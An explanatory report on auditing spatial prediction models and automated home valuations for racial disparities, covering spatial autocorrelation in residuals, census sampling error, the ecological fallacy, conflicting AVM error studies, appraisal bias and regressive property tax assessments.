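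The grid city disproves the theorem. When errors differ between east and west but the population is divided between north and south, both values of Moran's I are 0.67 and every other term in the formula is positive. The formula therefore implies a gap above zero, but the actual gap is zero. The theorem excludes residuals with a component that the spatial weights cancel out, but the northern and southern averages are still equal after that component is removed from this example.

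The proof gets the direction of an inequality wrong. It uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to set an upper limit on the sum Σ Ãᵢrᵢ, and a later step also sets an upper limit, but the proof combines the two and presents the result as a lower limit. It also assumes that the weights cannot produce a negative Moran's I, which the chessboard contradicts.

Used correctly, Cauchy–Schwarz gives a simple maximum that does not involve clustering:

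|gap| ≤ σ × n / √(n₁n₀)

where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. In the grid city, σ is 1 and the maximum is 2, which the north-south errors reach.

The report's own tests could have revealed the problem, because two of its 650 simulated datasets violated the bound, which cannot happen if the theorem is true. Most of the others passed because the claimed minimum was so small. At the main test setting, the squared gap was typically about 92,000 times as large. The report also uses a separate simulation to support its claim that the bound tightens when one group is much smaller than the other. But that simulation compares group sizes with the value of a formula that contains them, so it does not test whether the formula is true.

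Six human experts gave the Atlanta report an average of 5.7 out of 10 for rigour, while three language models gave it 7.8.

The report also compares seven real models, using data on 19,494 crimes in 169 census tracts. Models whose residuals were more clustered tended to have larger disparities, with a rank correlation of 0.536. This result is inconclusive (p = 0.22), because with only seven models a rank correlation would have to be nearly 0.8 to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. When the models did not use race as an input, the correlation was 0.179 (p = 0.70).

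That comparison uses a different measure of disparity from the theorem. The report groups tracts into eight categories by race and income, then divides the error in the worst category by the error in the best. Each test block has about 34 tracts, or roughly four per category, so the ratio could be high by chance. In one block, three of the models had typical errors between 440 and 988 on the natural logarithm of the crime rate. An error of 440 on that scale means that a forecast is wrong by a factor of more than 10¹⁹⁰, which looks more like the result of a faulty input than of poor extrapolation, the report's explanation.

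### Neighbourhood effects in Boston

In the Boston house-price example in *Intro to geospatial machine learning, Part 2*, clustering and reported group differences change in opposite directions. The first model predicts prices from each house's features and nearby crime. The second adds a separate adjustment for each neighbourhood, known as a neighbourhood fixed effect.

| | First model | With neighbourhood effects |
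|---|---|---|
| MAE | $183,140 | $105,697 |
| Moran's I of errors | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Reported MAPE, majority non-white tracts | 119% | 20% |
| Reported MAPE, majority-white tracts | 43% | 17% |
| Reported MAPE, low-income tracts | 115% | 21% |
| Reported MAPE, high-income tracts | 43% | 16% |
| Price used as the denominator | Predicted | Observed |

The code divides each error by the predicted price in the first model and by the observed price in the second. The two pairs of figures are therefore not comparable, and the apparent fall in the racial difference from 76 percentage points to three is unreliable.

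Dividing the error by the predicted price instead of the observed price can change the percentage a great deal. If a house sells for $500,000 and the model predicts $100,000, the error is 80% of the observed price but 400% of the predicted price. An over-prediction is a smaller percentage of the predicted price than of the observed price, and it can never reach 100% of the predicted price. The average error of 119% in majority non-white tracts therefore means that the first model predicted less than half the sale price for some homes there. The chapter warns only about over-prediction in those tracts.

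Comparing the errors in dollars is fairer. The chapter's figures imply an average price of about $597,000, so the MAE fell from 31% of the average price to 18%. The reported MAPE for all homes fell much further, from 74% to 18%. The change of denominator probably accounts for part of that larger fall, although MAPE also gives more weight to cheap homes. Neighbourhood effects may well have narrowed the racial difference, but the published figures are not enough to determine by how much. Recalculating the first model's percentages with observed prices would make that possible.

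Moran's I measures the clustered share of the variance, so it can rise even if the second model has less clustered error in dollars. If the variance fell in line with the square of the MAE, it dropped to a third of its original level. A Moran's I of 0.20 on a third of the variance is about half as much clustered error as 0.13 on all of it. Neighbourhood effects remove most differences between neighbourhood averages, so much of the remaining clustering is probably among nearby homes within the same neighbourhood.

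### When two clustered maps match by chance

Two clustered maps often correlate even when nothing connects them. Suppose the grid city's errors divide it in half, either east-west or north-south with equal probability, and its population is divided independently by the same rule. The two dividing lines coincide half the time, which produces the largest possible gap in one direction or the other. If the errors were scattered at random over the 16 squares, the probability of a gap that large would be only 2 in 12,870.

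A standard significance test treats each tract as an independent observation. When the error map and the demographic map both consist of large patches of similar values, the data contain far fewer independent observations than tracts.

Majumdar, Flynn and Mitra (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation*, measured how badly spatial clustering can mislead an audit. They used the real Black share of the population in the census tracts of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and generated 1,000 artificial maps of a yes-or-no outcome unrelated to race. They tested each map for a racial difference at the 5% level. The test reported a difference in 3% of cases when the outcomes had no spatial pattern and in 75% when they were strongly clustered.

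#### Effective sample size

One remedy is to estimate how many independent observations the data are worth, which statisticians call the effective sample size. The usual test of a correlation r from N observations calculates

t = r × √((N − 2) / (1 − r²))

Suppose a city has 200 tracts in 20 blocks of ten, and all the tracts in a block have the same residual and racial makeup. If the correlation between residual and racial makeup is r = 0.3, the p-value with N = 200 is about 0.00002. But the data contain only 20 distinct observations, and with N = 20 the p-value is 0.20.

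Real neighbourhoods in the same block are not identical, so analysts estimate the effective sample size from the clustering in both maps. If either map has no clustering, the ordinary test is about right. The race map is almost always clustered, so the ordinary test's accuracy depends mainly on how clustered the residuals are. Arthur (2024), in *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data*, notes that this approach works well for correlations but is hard to extend to other measures.

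#### Shuffling without destroying the clusters

The permutation test in the previous section shuffles residuals at random to find out whether they cluster. The same shuffle is a poor way to test whether they follow race, because it compares a clustered map with scattered ones. Arthur instead generates shuffled maps that are as clustered as the original:

1. Shuffle the values at random among the places.
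2. Change individual values, for example by swapping pairs, until Moran's I is back to its original level.
3. Calculate the correlation, or another measure, with the new map.
4. Repeat many times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one.

He applied this method to social statistics from France in the 1820s and 1830s. Wealth and lottery spending had a correlation of 0.493. The p-value was 0.0000016 under the standard test and 0.002 under his method, so the correlation was still significant, but the evidence for it was much weaker. Literacy and army desertion had a correlation of 0.41, and the p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.106. Among ten pairs of strongly clustered variables, most were significant under ordinary shuffling, but only two were under his method.

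The method becomes unreliable when Moran's I is above about 0.7. The value for race can be higher than that in segregated cities, and the Atlanta report gives 0.785 for the city's majority-Black tracts. An auditor could leave the race map as it is and resample only the residuals, which are usually less clustered.

A gap that could have arisen by chance can still do harm. If a city has over-assessed homes in Black neighbourhoods, the owners have paid too much tax even if the gap is not statistically significant. A significance test is more useful for judging whether the gap is systematically connected with race, and whether the same model would probably produce a similar gap in another city.

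### What spatial filtering can remove

Majumdar and colleagues propose a different adjustment, called eigenvector spatial filtering. The eigenvectors of the spatial weights are map patterns that range from broad, such as a gradient across the city, to fine, such as a chessboard. The analyst uses a regression to estimate the part of each variable that a few of these patterns account for, subtracts it, and tests whether the remainders are still correlated with each other.

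They tried this on the locations of Chicago's bike-share stations. Before filtering, the number of stations in a tract was significantly associated with both the Black share of its population (p = 0.007) and its median income. After filtering, neither association was significant, and the p-value for the Black share was 0.27 or 0.35, depending on how they chose the patterns.

The filtered result does not mean that Black neighbourhoods have as many stations as others. Racial segregation in Chicago is a broad spatial pattern, so a filter that removes broad patterns also removes much of the racial difference. In the grid city with north-south errors, subtracting only the broadest north-south pattern cuts the gap from 2 to about 0.2, although the model and its errors are unchanged. Majumdar and colleagues warn that it is not enough to show that a service has no bias beyond the underlying spatial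 pattern, because this may perpetuate existing inequities.

Restricted spatial regression, another spatial adjustment, forces the spatial part of the model to be unrelated to the variable of interest. *Spatial Confounding* (2026), a review of methods for separating a variable's effect from that of an unmeasured factor that varies by location, concludes that this restriction leaves the confounding unaccounted for and gives the same biased estimates as a model with no spatial part.

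Huang (2026) proves in *The Spatial Confounding Endgame* that some of these problems have no purely statistical solution. If the data come from a regular grid of fixed resolution and the analyst does not know the spatial pattern of the unmeasured factor, the data are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. Filtering with a fixed number of eigenvectors does not converge on the true effect even as the data become more detailed. To do better, the analyst needs stronger assumptions or additional information, such as changes over time.

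These results apply to estimates of why errors and race are related. A raw group gap requires no such assumptions, because it only describes how the errors are distributed. An auditor should therefore report the unfiltered gap and use filtering only to test whether an association remains at a finer scale.

### Sampling error in the census figures

The race and income figures are uncertain too. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports that an average tract had only about 135 completed ACS interviews from 2007 to 2011. Margins of error were about 75% larger than in the 2000 census long form, which the ACS replaced. The Census Bureau increased the sample in 2011, but the paper notes that ACS estimates are less reliable for smaller areas, and that five-year estimates that include 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the survey, have wider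 margins of error.

Estimates for small subgroups have the largest relative errors. *Reducing Uncertainty in the American Community Survey through Data-Driven Regionalization* found that in 72.8% of tracts, the margin of error for the number of children under five in poverty was larger than the estimate. One Brooklyn tract had an estimated 169 such children, plus or minus 174.

An auditor can use the margin of error to calculate how likely a tract is to be in the wrong group. *Quantifying uncertainty due to sampling error in a social vulnerability index* explains that an ACS margin is 1.645 standard errors. A tract with an estimated Black share of 52% and a margin of six points therefore has a standard error of 3.6 points, and the chance that its true share is below half is about 29%.

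Tracts assigned to the wrong group usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose the true gap is 10, the groups are the same size, and 10% of the tracts in each belong in the other. If those tracts have residuals typical of their true group, the measured gap is 8.

Donegan, Chun and Griffith (2021), in *Modeling Community Health with Areal Data*, found that ACS estimates tend to be less reliable in poor areas and in areas where most residents are Black, Hispanic or American Indian. There were exceptions. In Milwaukee, estimates of the share of college graduates were more precise in poorer tracts, where that share was often close to zero. They also explain that sampling error tends to weaken simple correlations and make mapped values look less clustered than they are, so an analyst who relies on the map will overestimate the effective sample size.

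In a regression with several variables, sampling error can raise or lower a coefficient. Suppose a model's errors depend only on income, and the gap in average error between Black and other neighbourhoods is 6. With perfect data, adding income to the regression would reduce the race coefficient to zero. But if 30% of the variation in measured income within each group is sampling noise, adding income will remove only 70% of the gap. The race coefficient will be 1.8, even though race has no separate connection with the errors.

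Attempts to remove the noise can introduce another racial pattern. Donegan and colleagues used a model without spatial information to adjust estimates of health insurance coverage in Milwaukee. The model pulled uncertain estimates towards the county average, and it shifted the estimates for all the mostly Black and Hispanic inner-city tracts in the same direction. A version that pulled estimates towards the local average showed no obvious pattern of this kind.

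An auditor can test how sensitive the gap is to uncertainty in the census figures by drawing a random value for each tract from within its margin of error, regrouping the tracts and recalculating the gap. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a range of results. This does not correct a gap that sampling error has shrunk, because each draw adds noise to figures that already contain some. *B-Fair* models the uncertain demographic makeup directly and reports a range for its final fairness measure.

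### From neighbourhoods to people

A gap in error between neighbourhoods may differ from the gap between people, and assuming they are the same is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose a model undervalues homes in two neighbourhoods of 100 homes each. The figures below are the average residuals.

| | Black owners | Other owners | All homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood with 80 Black owners | +$5,000 | +$20,000 | +$8,000 |
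| Neighbourhood with 20 Black owners | +$1,000 | +$4,000 | +$3,400 |
| Both neighbourhoods | +$4,200 | +$7,200 | +$5,700 |

The average undervaluation is larger in the mostly Black neighbourhood, but non-Black owners have a larger average undervaluation than Black owners in both neighbourhoods and overall. An auditor with only the neighbourhood averages would correctly identify the neighbourhood with the larger error but would be wrong about which owners undervaluation affects most.

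Neighbourhood data can still place limits on the individual figures when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose a model values 70% of the homes in an area to within 10% of their sale price, and Black families own 80% of the homes. If the model is that accurate for all the homes with other owners, it is that accurate for 62.5% of Black-owned homes. If it is that accurate for none of the homes with other owners, the figure for Black-owned homes is 87.5%. With 95% Black ownership, the range narrows to between 68.4% and 73.7%, so area averages are most informative about individuals where segregation is most extreme.

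For sale prices or loans, the auditor may be able to obtain each person's race or estimate it from their name and address, but estimating it introduces errors. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) tested such a method in an analysis of insurance premiums. Misclassification varied with the racial makeup of the ZIP code and was greater in more homogeneous areas, even after controls for income, poverty and unemployment. The paper concludes that these errors can create false correlations at the ZIP-code level.

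A forecast of ride counts by area has no residuals for individual people, so an auditor can report only how errors differ between areas.

### Where people spend their time

Even with a perfect record of each person's race and home address, an audit can misidentify who is affected by an error, because the people who order rides in an area may live elsewhere. If a model under-predicts late-night demand downtown, an audit based on residents would assign the resulting shortage of rides to the people who live there, not to the workers waiting for a ride home.

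Lettich and colleagues propose grouping people by their activity space, the places where they regularly spend time. Their method divides each person's movements into stops and journeys, then links the person to areas based on how often and how long they stop there. It repeats this with several sets of boundaries and uses a scan statistic to look for a combination of areas whose regular visitors receive unusual results from the model.

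The areas do not have to be next to each other. In the paper's main hypothetical example, a model approves loans for 40% of people whose weekly routine includes one residential block, one place of worship and a cheap supermarket in a poor area, and for 60% of everyone else. The model has no information about religion or class, but this combination of places could stand in for them. An audit that assigned each person to a single address could miss the pattern.

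The method compares the model's decisions or predictions, not its errors, so an auditor can use it without observed outcomes. However, a difference could reflect real differences between the groups. An auditor who has observed outcomes could group residuals in the same way if the model makes a separate prediction for each person. This grouping would not work directly for a forecast of total demand in a grid square.

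Lettich and colleagues tested their method on thousands of synthetic datasets with planted unfair patterns. The method detected the unfairness effectively, but its precision in locating the affected areas depended on the size of the zones. An audit of a real city would need detailed location records. The comparison with North Carolina voter records showed that existing phone data are less likely to capture older and non-white people, so some of the groups an auditor most wants to examine may be poorly represented.

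## Errors in automated home valuation and property assessment

Auditors can measure the error in each automated home valuation by comparing it with the home's later sale price. The results so far conflict. The Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, found larger errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods, while a company that sells automated valuations found no connection between errors and race.

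### How an AVM works and how analysts check it

An automated valuation model (AVM) is software that estimates a home's market value without an appraiser's judgement, usually from records of floor area, age, number of rooms, location and past sales. Some AVMs estimate how much each feature adds to the price, some use recent sales of similar homes nearby, and some update the home's last sale price with a local price index. Many combine several of these estimates.

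Suppose three similar homes nearby recently sold for $190, $200 and $210 per square foot. An AVM that averages them would value a 1,500-square-foot home at $300,000. If the home has a leaking roof that no database records, it might sell for $270,000. The residual is then −$30,000, which means the AVM over-predicted.

For a fair test, an automated valuation model (AVM) must produce its estimate before it has any information about the price. Once a seller lists a home, an AVM that uses asking prices can move its estimate close to the eventual sale price. This reduces its measured error without making it any better at valuing homes that are not for sale, such as those of owners who want to refinance. The test also excludes homes that never sell.

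The analyst also has to remove transfers that were not ordinary sales. *Promises and Pitfalls of a New Early Warning System for Gentrification* (Vergara, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) found that 26% of 101,798 recorded home transfers in Buffalo, New York, had a price below $5. If a parent transfers a $100,000 house to a child for $1, an accurate valuation would appear to be about 10 million per cent too high.

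### The same dollar error on a cheaper home

Studies of automated valuation models (AVMs) usually divide the size of the error by the sale price. A $15,000 error is 10% of the price of a $150,000 home but 5% of the price of a $300,000 one. If homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sell for less, an AVM with the same average dollar error everywhere will have a larger percentage error there.

The percentage error still matters to borrowers. Suppose two buyers each want to borrow 90% of the price, and the automated valuation model (AVM) undervalues both homes by $15,000.

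| Sale price | Loan | AVM value | Loan as a share of AVM value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $135,000 | $135,000 | 100% |
| $300,000 | $270,000 | $285,000 | 95% |

A lender with a loan-to-value limit of 95% would turn down the loan for the cheaper home and approve the loan for the more expensive one. The automated valuation model (AVM) was equally accurate in dollars for both homes, but the larger percentage error harms the buyer of the cheaper one. To find out whether an AVM also has less useful information about one neighbourhood than another, an analyst has to compare homes with similar prices.

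### Larger errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods

In *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, a 2024 article in the US housing department's journal *Cityscape*, Zhu, Neal and Young compared AVM errors in majority-Black and majority-white neighbourhoods. Adding data on property condition and using more sophisticated machine learning helped them measure the errors and identify what contributed to them, but the errors were still larger in majority-Black neighbourhoods.

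Data on a home's condition can reduce noise, and a more flexible model can reduce bias. The remaining gap could come from missing features, fewer comparable sales, or lower home prices, which make the same dollar error a larger percentage error.

An Urban Institute report by the same three researchers and Judah Axelrod covers Atlanta and Memphis, combining American Community Survey data with property records and data from Cape Analytics, a company that assesses properties from aerial images. According to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*, valuation error was up to five percentage points larger in majority-Black neighbourhoods, even after the researchers controlled for poorer property condition. On a $150,000 home, that difference would be up to $7,500.

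#### Formerly redlined areas

In the 1930s, the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation graded neighbourhoods for mortgage lending on maps, from "Best" to "Hazardous". Neal, Perry and Zhu, in *To Err Is Automated*, compared these maps with ordinary sales of single-family homes in Atlanta in 2018. Majority-Black neighbourhoods accounted for 76.9% of the sales in areas graded Hazardous and 59.2% of those in areas graded Declining. All the sales in areas graded Best were in majority-white neighbourhoods.

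The average size of the AVM error also differed widely:

| Neighbourhoods | Error as a share of sale price |
|---|---|
| Majority-white | 12.5% |
| Majority-Black | 31.1% |
| Majority-Black and historically redlined | 43.1% |

Lower prices in majority-Black neighbourhoods could account for much of this difference, because the error is measured as a percentage of price. Neal and colleagues estimate that prices in these neighbourhoods are 64.2% lower than in majority-white ones, other factors held constant. If average prices differed by that much and the dollar errors were identical, a 12.5% error in majority-white neighbourhoods would correspond to an error of about 35% in majority-Black ones, more than the 31.1% they found.

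With sale price and other factors held constant in the regression, the error was 5.7 percentage points greater in historically redlined areas. For a home that sold for $148,296, that is an additional $8,453. Because the regression compares homes with the same sale price, lower prices in the denominator of the percentage error cannot explain the difference.

Neal and colleagues distinguish this direct association from an indirect one, in which redlining lowers home values and the lower values affect AVM accuracy. They estimate that homes in redlined areas sell for 49.3% less, holding other factors constant. They call this undervaluation, but the estimate measures a difference in sale prices, not AVM error.

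The 5.7-point figure does not prove that redlining caused the errors. The agency's graders considered conditions that already existed, including the age and state of the housing. If some of those differences have lasted and the regression omits them, its estimate for redlining will include their effect. These percentages also do not show whether the AVM valued the homes too high or too low.

### Why the Veros study found no gap

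Veros Real Estate Solutions, which sells an AVM, reached a different conclusion after comparing the AVM's values with purchase prices in 50 Chicago ZIP codes. Reena Agrawal, who wrote the study with Veros's chief economist, Eric Fox, told National Mortgage News that the median absolute error did not vary with an area's racial composition. The estimated effects for mostly Black, Hispanic and Asian areas were one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) or less and were not statistically significant.

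The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Urban Institute report | Neal and colleagues | Veros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Atlanta and Memphis | Atlanta | 50 ZIP codes in Chicago |
| Error measure | Error as a share of sale price | Error as a share of sale price | Median absolute error |
| Controls | Property condition | Sale price and other factors | Housing characteristics such as median age, number of rooms and share of homes sold |
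| Comparison | Majority-Black and majority-white neighbourhoods | Redlined and other areas | Racial composition |
| Difference in error | Up to 5 points | 5.7 points | Not significant |

Using the median error could hide a real gap between areas. Suppose an automated valuation model's errors on five homes in one area are 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 8%, while in another they are 4%, 5%, 6%, 30% and 45%. The median is 6% in both, but the mean is 6% in the first area and 18% in the second. If the model lacks data on the condition of homes, a few in very poor repair could produce this pattern. However, a single mistaken record can distort the mean, and the median is less sensitive to such mistakes.

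ZIP codes are also large enough that averaging over them can hide part of a racial gap. With only 50 ZIP codes, a simple correlation between race and error would have to be at least about 0.28 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The study could therefore have missed a moderate association.

Veros controlled for the age and size of homes, which could also have hidden part of a gap if the AVM performs poorly on old or small homes and these are more common in Black neighbourhoods. But the Urban Institute researchers also used controls and still found a gap.

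Both results could be correct. Agrawal attributed the disagreement to different models, and an automated valuation model with better data could have smaller disparities in error than the ones the Urban Institute examined. Chicago may also differ from Atlanta and Memphis. Agrawal said Veros planned to test other metropolitan areas. Researchers would need to run both sets of models on the same sales and calculate both error measures to identify the reason for the disagreement.

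Veros was testing its own product, so it had a commercial interest in the result, and it chose the city, the measure and the controls. The finding may still be right. Independent researchers could check how much each choice affected it if they had the individual valuations and sale prices.

According to the property news site GlobeSt, a Veros study of the company's VeroVALUE AVM looked for a correlation between an area's racial composition and the number of homes the AVM undervalued or overvalued by more than 15%. Veros said it found no evidence of racial bias. This measure captures large errors that a median can miss. It would also show the direction of those errors if the study counted undervalued and overvalued homes separately.

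Veros argued that automated valuation models (AVMs) have an advantage over appraisers because they do not consider the demographic characteristics of buyers, sellers or neighbourhoods. This rules out one form of discrimination, lowering a valuation because of an owner's race, but as Zhu and colleagues point out, the models' errors can still be unequal.

### When the sale price is disputed

All these tests treat the sale price as the correct value. But if buyers pay less for a home because it is in a Black neighbourhood, an AVM that predicts the lower price exactly has a residual of zero, so an audit based on sale prices cannot detect the undervaluation.

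Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* estimates how much homes in Black neighbourhoods might be undervalued. Median home values were 55% lower in majority-Black census tracts than in white ones. After the researchers adjusted for the homes and for neighbourhood features such as schools, transport and shops, a difference of 23% remained, or about $48,000 per home. At that rate, a home that would sell for $300,000 in a white neighbourhood would sell for $231,000 in a majority-Black one. An automated valuation model that predicted $231,000 would match the sale price and so have no measurable error.

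Edward Pinto and Tobias Peter of the American Enterprise Institute argue that the 23% mostly reflects socio-economic differences. They reduced the estimate to 16% by comparing neighbourhoods with similar incomes, and to 9% by also replacing most of the other controls. In another analysis, they added a credit-risk score and the share of mortgages that went to a single applicant, which lowered the estimate to 8%.

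The Brookings researchers reply that the income comparison left out many poor and rich neighbourhoods, and that the share of single applicants partly stands in for race. About 70% of approved Black applicants have no co-applicant, compared with 50% of white ones. Their own alternative models gave estimates from 15% to 29%. They consider racial discrimination the best available explanation but acknowledge that they do not know exactly what causes the difference. The dispute is partly about whether income and credit influence home prices separately from discrimination or are part of how discrimination affects them, which more data on home sales would not settle.

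#### Human appraisals

Evidence on appraisers uses yet another measure. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, analysed more than 12 million appraisals from 2015 to 2020. It counted how often an appraiser valued a home below the price that the buyer and seller had agreed:

| Neighbourhood | Appraisals below the agreed price |
|---|---|
| Majority-white | 7.4% |
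| Majority-Black | 12.5% |
| Majority-Latino | 15.5% |

This measure records whether an appraisal falls below the agreed price, so unlike an average absolute error, it shows the direction of the error but not its size. An appraisal $500 below the agreed price counts the same as one $50,000 below it. A low appraisal can reduce how much a bank will lend or cause a sale to fall through. Brookings reports that the pattern remained after Freddie Mac controlled for property and neighbourhood characteristics, although Freddie Mac did not publish those results.

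These rates are not directly comparable with AVM errors, because appraisers usually know the agreed price and most of their valuations match or exceed it. An AVM that does not use that price would fall below it about half the time even if it did not tend to predict too low. The Urban Institute researchers acknowledge other studies in which AVMs had smaller biases than appraisals, but caution that AVMs may not close the racial gap.

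### Weaker evidence from Buffalo and Cincinnati

Researchers have also checked housing models that predict something other than current market value. Vergara and colleagues built an early-warning system for gentrification in Buffalo. It predicts what share of homes in each grid square will sell in the coming period, based on past sales in that square and the squares around it. A high sales rate can help a city decide where to investigate, but it does not prove that residents are being forced out.

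They examined the errors for 851 squares in 2018 with a regression that included the Black and Hispanic shares of residents, income and the actual share of homes sold. Their paper describes the error as the predicted minus the observed share in one place and the reverse in another. Only the first description fits their finding that the model under-predicts where many homes sell. With the sign reversed to give observed minus predicted, the results are:

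| An increase of two standard deviations in... | Change in the residual |
|---|---|
| Black share of residents | −0.01 points (not significant) |
| Hispanic share of residents | +0.6 points |
| Income (logarithm) | +1.0 point |
| Actual share of homes sold | +10.5 points |

By this reading, the model under-predicts slightly more in Hispanic and higher-income areas. The paper's text gives the same result for Hispanic areas but reports under-prediction in lower-income areas.

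The near-zero result for Black residents depends on the control for actual sales, which means it compares squares where the same share of homes sold. In a separate regression, sales were 1.5 percentage points higher in squares with more Black residents. The model fails to predict nearly all of such differences: two standard deviations of actual sales is roughly 11 points, of which 10.5 remain in the residual. Without the control, the estimated under-prediction would be about 1.4 points greater in squares with more Black residents than in those with fewer. The same calculation reverses the income result, giving about 0.4 points more under-prediction in lower-income squares, which agrees with the paper's text. These figures are approximate because the regressions also adjust for spatial clustering.

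This is mostly compression towards the mean, with forecasts too low where turnover is high and too high where it is low. The average share of homes sold was about 7.6%, so an additional error of 1.4 points is not trivial. If the city used the forecasts to decide where to protect residents from displacement, it could overlook some Black and low-income areas with high turnover.

*Predicting the Past*, the Cincinnati study, offers a clearer null result. It used current property records to estimate the value assessors gave each building in 1933. The size of the percentage error had a correlation of −0.045 with the Black share of a tract's residents, 0.053 with the white share and 0.070 with median income. Even the largest of these accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in the size of the errors.

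This result may not apply to modern AVMs. Assessors in 1933 based their values on construction costs, often taken from standard tables, so location affected those values less than it affects sale prices. The federal government's 1936 underwriting manual then ranked the racial and socio-economic composition of an area above the features of the property. Modern AVMs predict prices in a market that those practices helped to shape.

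The Cincinnati test also compares errors in 1933 values with the 2020 population, and many neighbourhoods changed greatly in between. The reported accuracy figures leave out the cheapest and most expensive 5% of properties, where compression would be strongest. The correlations are therefore good evidence that this model's accuracy does not vary much with present-day demographics, but they are of little use for judging the errors that homeowners faced in 1933 or face now.

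### Property tax assessments

Local governments use similar models to set property taxes, because they have to value every home and only a small share sell each year. Here an over-prediction costs the owner money. Analysts measure it with the assessment ratio:

assessment ratio = assessed value / sale price

If the law requires assessors to use full market value, a correct assessment has a ratio of assessed value to market value of 1. Some places use a fraction instead, such as Cook County, Illinois, where the target for homes is 10% of market value. Fairness depends on whether homes in the same jurisdiction have the same ratio. With full-value assessments, the average ratio equals 1 minus the mean percentage error.

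Assessments are regressive if the ratio falls as home values rise. Suppose a town has two homes and needs $11,400 in tax:

| | Cheaper home | More expensive home |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Assessed value | $120,000 | $450,000 |
| Assessment ratio | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Tax at a rate of 2% | $2,400 | $9,000 |
| Tax with correct assessments, at 1.9% | $1,900 | $9,500 |

Because of the errors, the owner of the cheaper home pays $500 more in tax and the owner of the expensive home pays $500 less. The town still collects the same amount, so the problem doesn't show up in its budget.

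Christopher Berry of the University of Chicago examined millions of home sales across the United States in *Reassessing the Property Tax* (2021). He found that within a jurisdiction, homes in the bottom tenth by value had an effective tax rate more than twice that of homes in the top tenth.

Compression can produce a difference of that size. If a model predicts the logarithm of price, the assessment ratio varies with price raised to the power −(1 − R²). When the most expensive homes sell for eight times as much as the cheapest, an R² of 0.67 makes the ratio for the cheapest homes about twice the ratio for the most expensive. With an R² of 0.9, it would be 23% higher.

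#### Race and assessments

In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard used data on 118 million US homes to study racial differences in property tax. They compared homes with the same tax rates and public services, so any difference in tax relative to market value had to come from assessments. Black and Hispanic residents had a tax burden 10% to 13% higher.

Researchers have identified two causes of racial inequality in property assessments. The first is that assessments respond less than market prices do to the characteristics of a neighbourhood. If a busy road or poor transport reduces sale prices by 20% but assessments by only 10%, a home that would otherwise be worth $200,000 sells for $160,000 but is assessed at $180,000. The assessment is 1.125 times the sale price, so the owner pays too much property tax. Black and Hispanic residents are more likely to live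 in neighbourhoods where this happens. The second cause is racial differences in who appeals against an assessment and who wins, which can make taxes unequal even if the original model treats everyone alike.

The 2026 study of assessments described earlier supports the first explanation, since adding census variables lowered assessed values in low-income and predominantly Black neighbourhoods.

Berry's research and a 2017 *Chicago Tribune* investigation found that assessors in Cook County had overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Fritz Kaegi became the county's assessor in December 2018 and introduced a new residential model, whose code his office publishes. The earlier studies therefore do not measure the current model's errors.

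#### Why noisy prices can make fair assessments look regressive

A sale price is an imperfect measure of what a home is worth. One seller may need to move quickly and accept a low offer, while another finds a buyer who especially wants the house. Suppose two identical homes are each worth $200,000 and correctly assessed at that amount. One sells for $180,000 and the other for $220,000. Their ratios of assessment to sale price are 1.11 and 0.91, so the home with the lower price appears over-assessed.

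Let v be the logarithm of a home's true value, u the noise in the sale price and w the error in the assessment. Then

log sale price = v + u

log assessed value = v + w

log assessment ratio = w − u

Assume that neither error is related to the true value or to the other error, so the assessments are not regressive. If the analyst plots the log ratio against the log sale price, the noise u appears in both with opposite signs. The slope is

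−Var(u) / (Var(v) + Var(u))

If the standard deviation on the log scale is 0.5 for true values and 0.1 for the noise, the slope is −0.04, and the ratio appears to fall by about 3% each time the price doubles. If the standard deviation of true values is only 0.2, the slope is −0.2 and the apparent fall is 13%. The illusion is therefore strongest where homes have similar values.

Noise is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one Berry found. Its standard deviation would have to be about 70% as large as that of true values for noise alone to double the ratio between homes whose prices differ by a factor of eight. In the first example, sale prices would typically have to differ from true values by around 35%.

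Sorting homes by assessed value instead of sale price creates the opposite bias, because the assessment error is now in both quantities. With fair assessments, the results are:

| Value used to sort the homes | Covariance with the log ratio | Assessments appear |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | −Var(u) | Regressive |
| Assessed value | +Var(w) | Progressive |
| Average of the two | (Var(w) − Var(u)) / 2 | Fair if the two errors have equal variance |

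The International Association of Assessing Officers uses an average of assessed value and sale price in its price-related bias measure. This average works well when assessments and sale prices are about equally noisy, but it can hide regressivity when assessments are much noisier.

Researchers can also use two sales of the same home. Write s₁ and s₂ for the log prices, adjusted for changes in the local market, and a for the log assessed value. The true slope of assessments against value is

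Cov(a, s₂) / Cov(s₁, s₂)

A slope below 1 indicates regressive assessments. The noise in one sale is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it affects neither covariance. The method fails if the home changed substantially between the sales, for example through a major renovation. Homes that sell twice in a few years may also be unusual.

A comparison by race avoids the sorting problem because the analyst does not use the sale price to form the groups. But noise in sale prices can still distort the average ratio of assessment to sale price. Suppose every home is worth $100,000 and has a correct assessment. In one neighbourhood, half sell for $90,000 and half for $110,000, which gives an average ratio of 1.01. In another, half sell for $70,000 and half for $130,000, and the average is 1.10. The second neighbourhood looks over-assessed only because its prices vary more. Dividing total assessed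 value by total sales gives the correct answer of 1 in both.

### The US rule on AVMs

Six federal agencies have issued a joint rule on the use of AVMs in mortgage lending. It took effect on 1 October 2025, according to FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), which the Federal Housing Finance Agency published. The agency still listed the rule with that date in July 2026. Lenders and other institutions that the rule covers must have policies and controls designed to:

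- produce estimates that lenders can rely on with confidence
- stop anyone from manipulating the data
- keep conflicts of interest out of the process where possible
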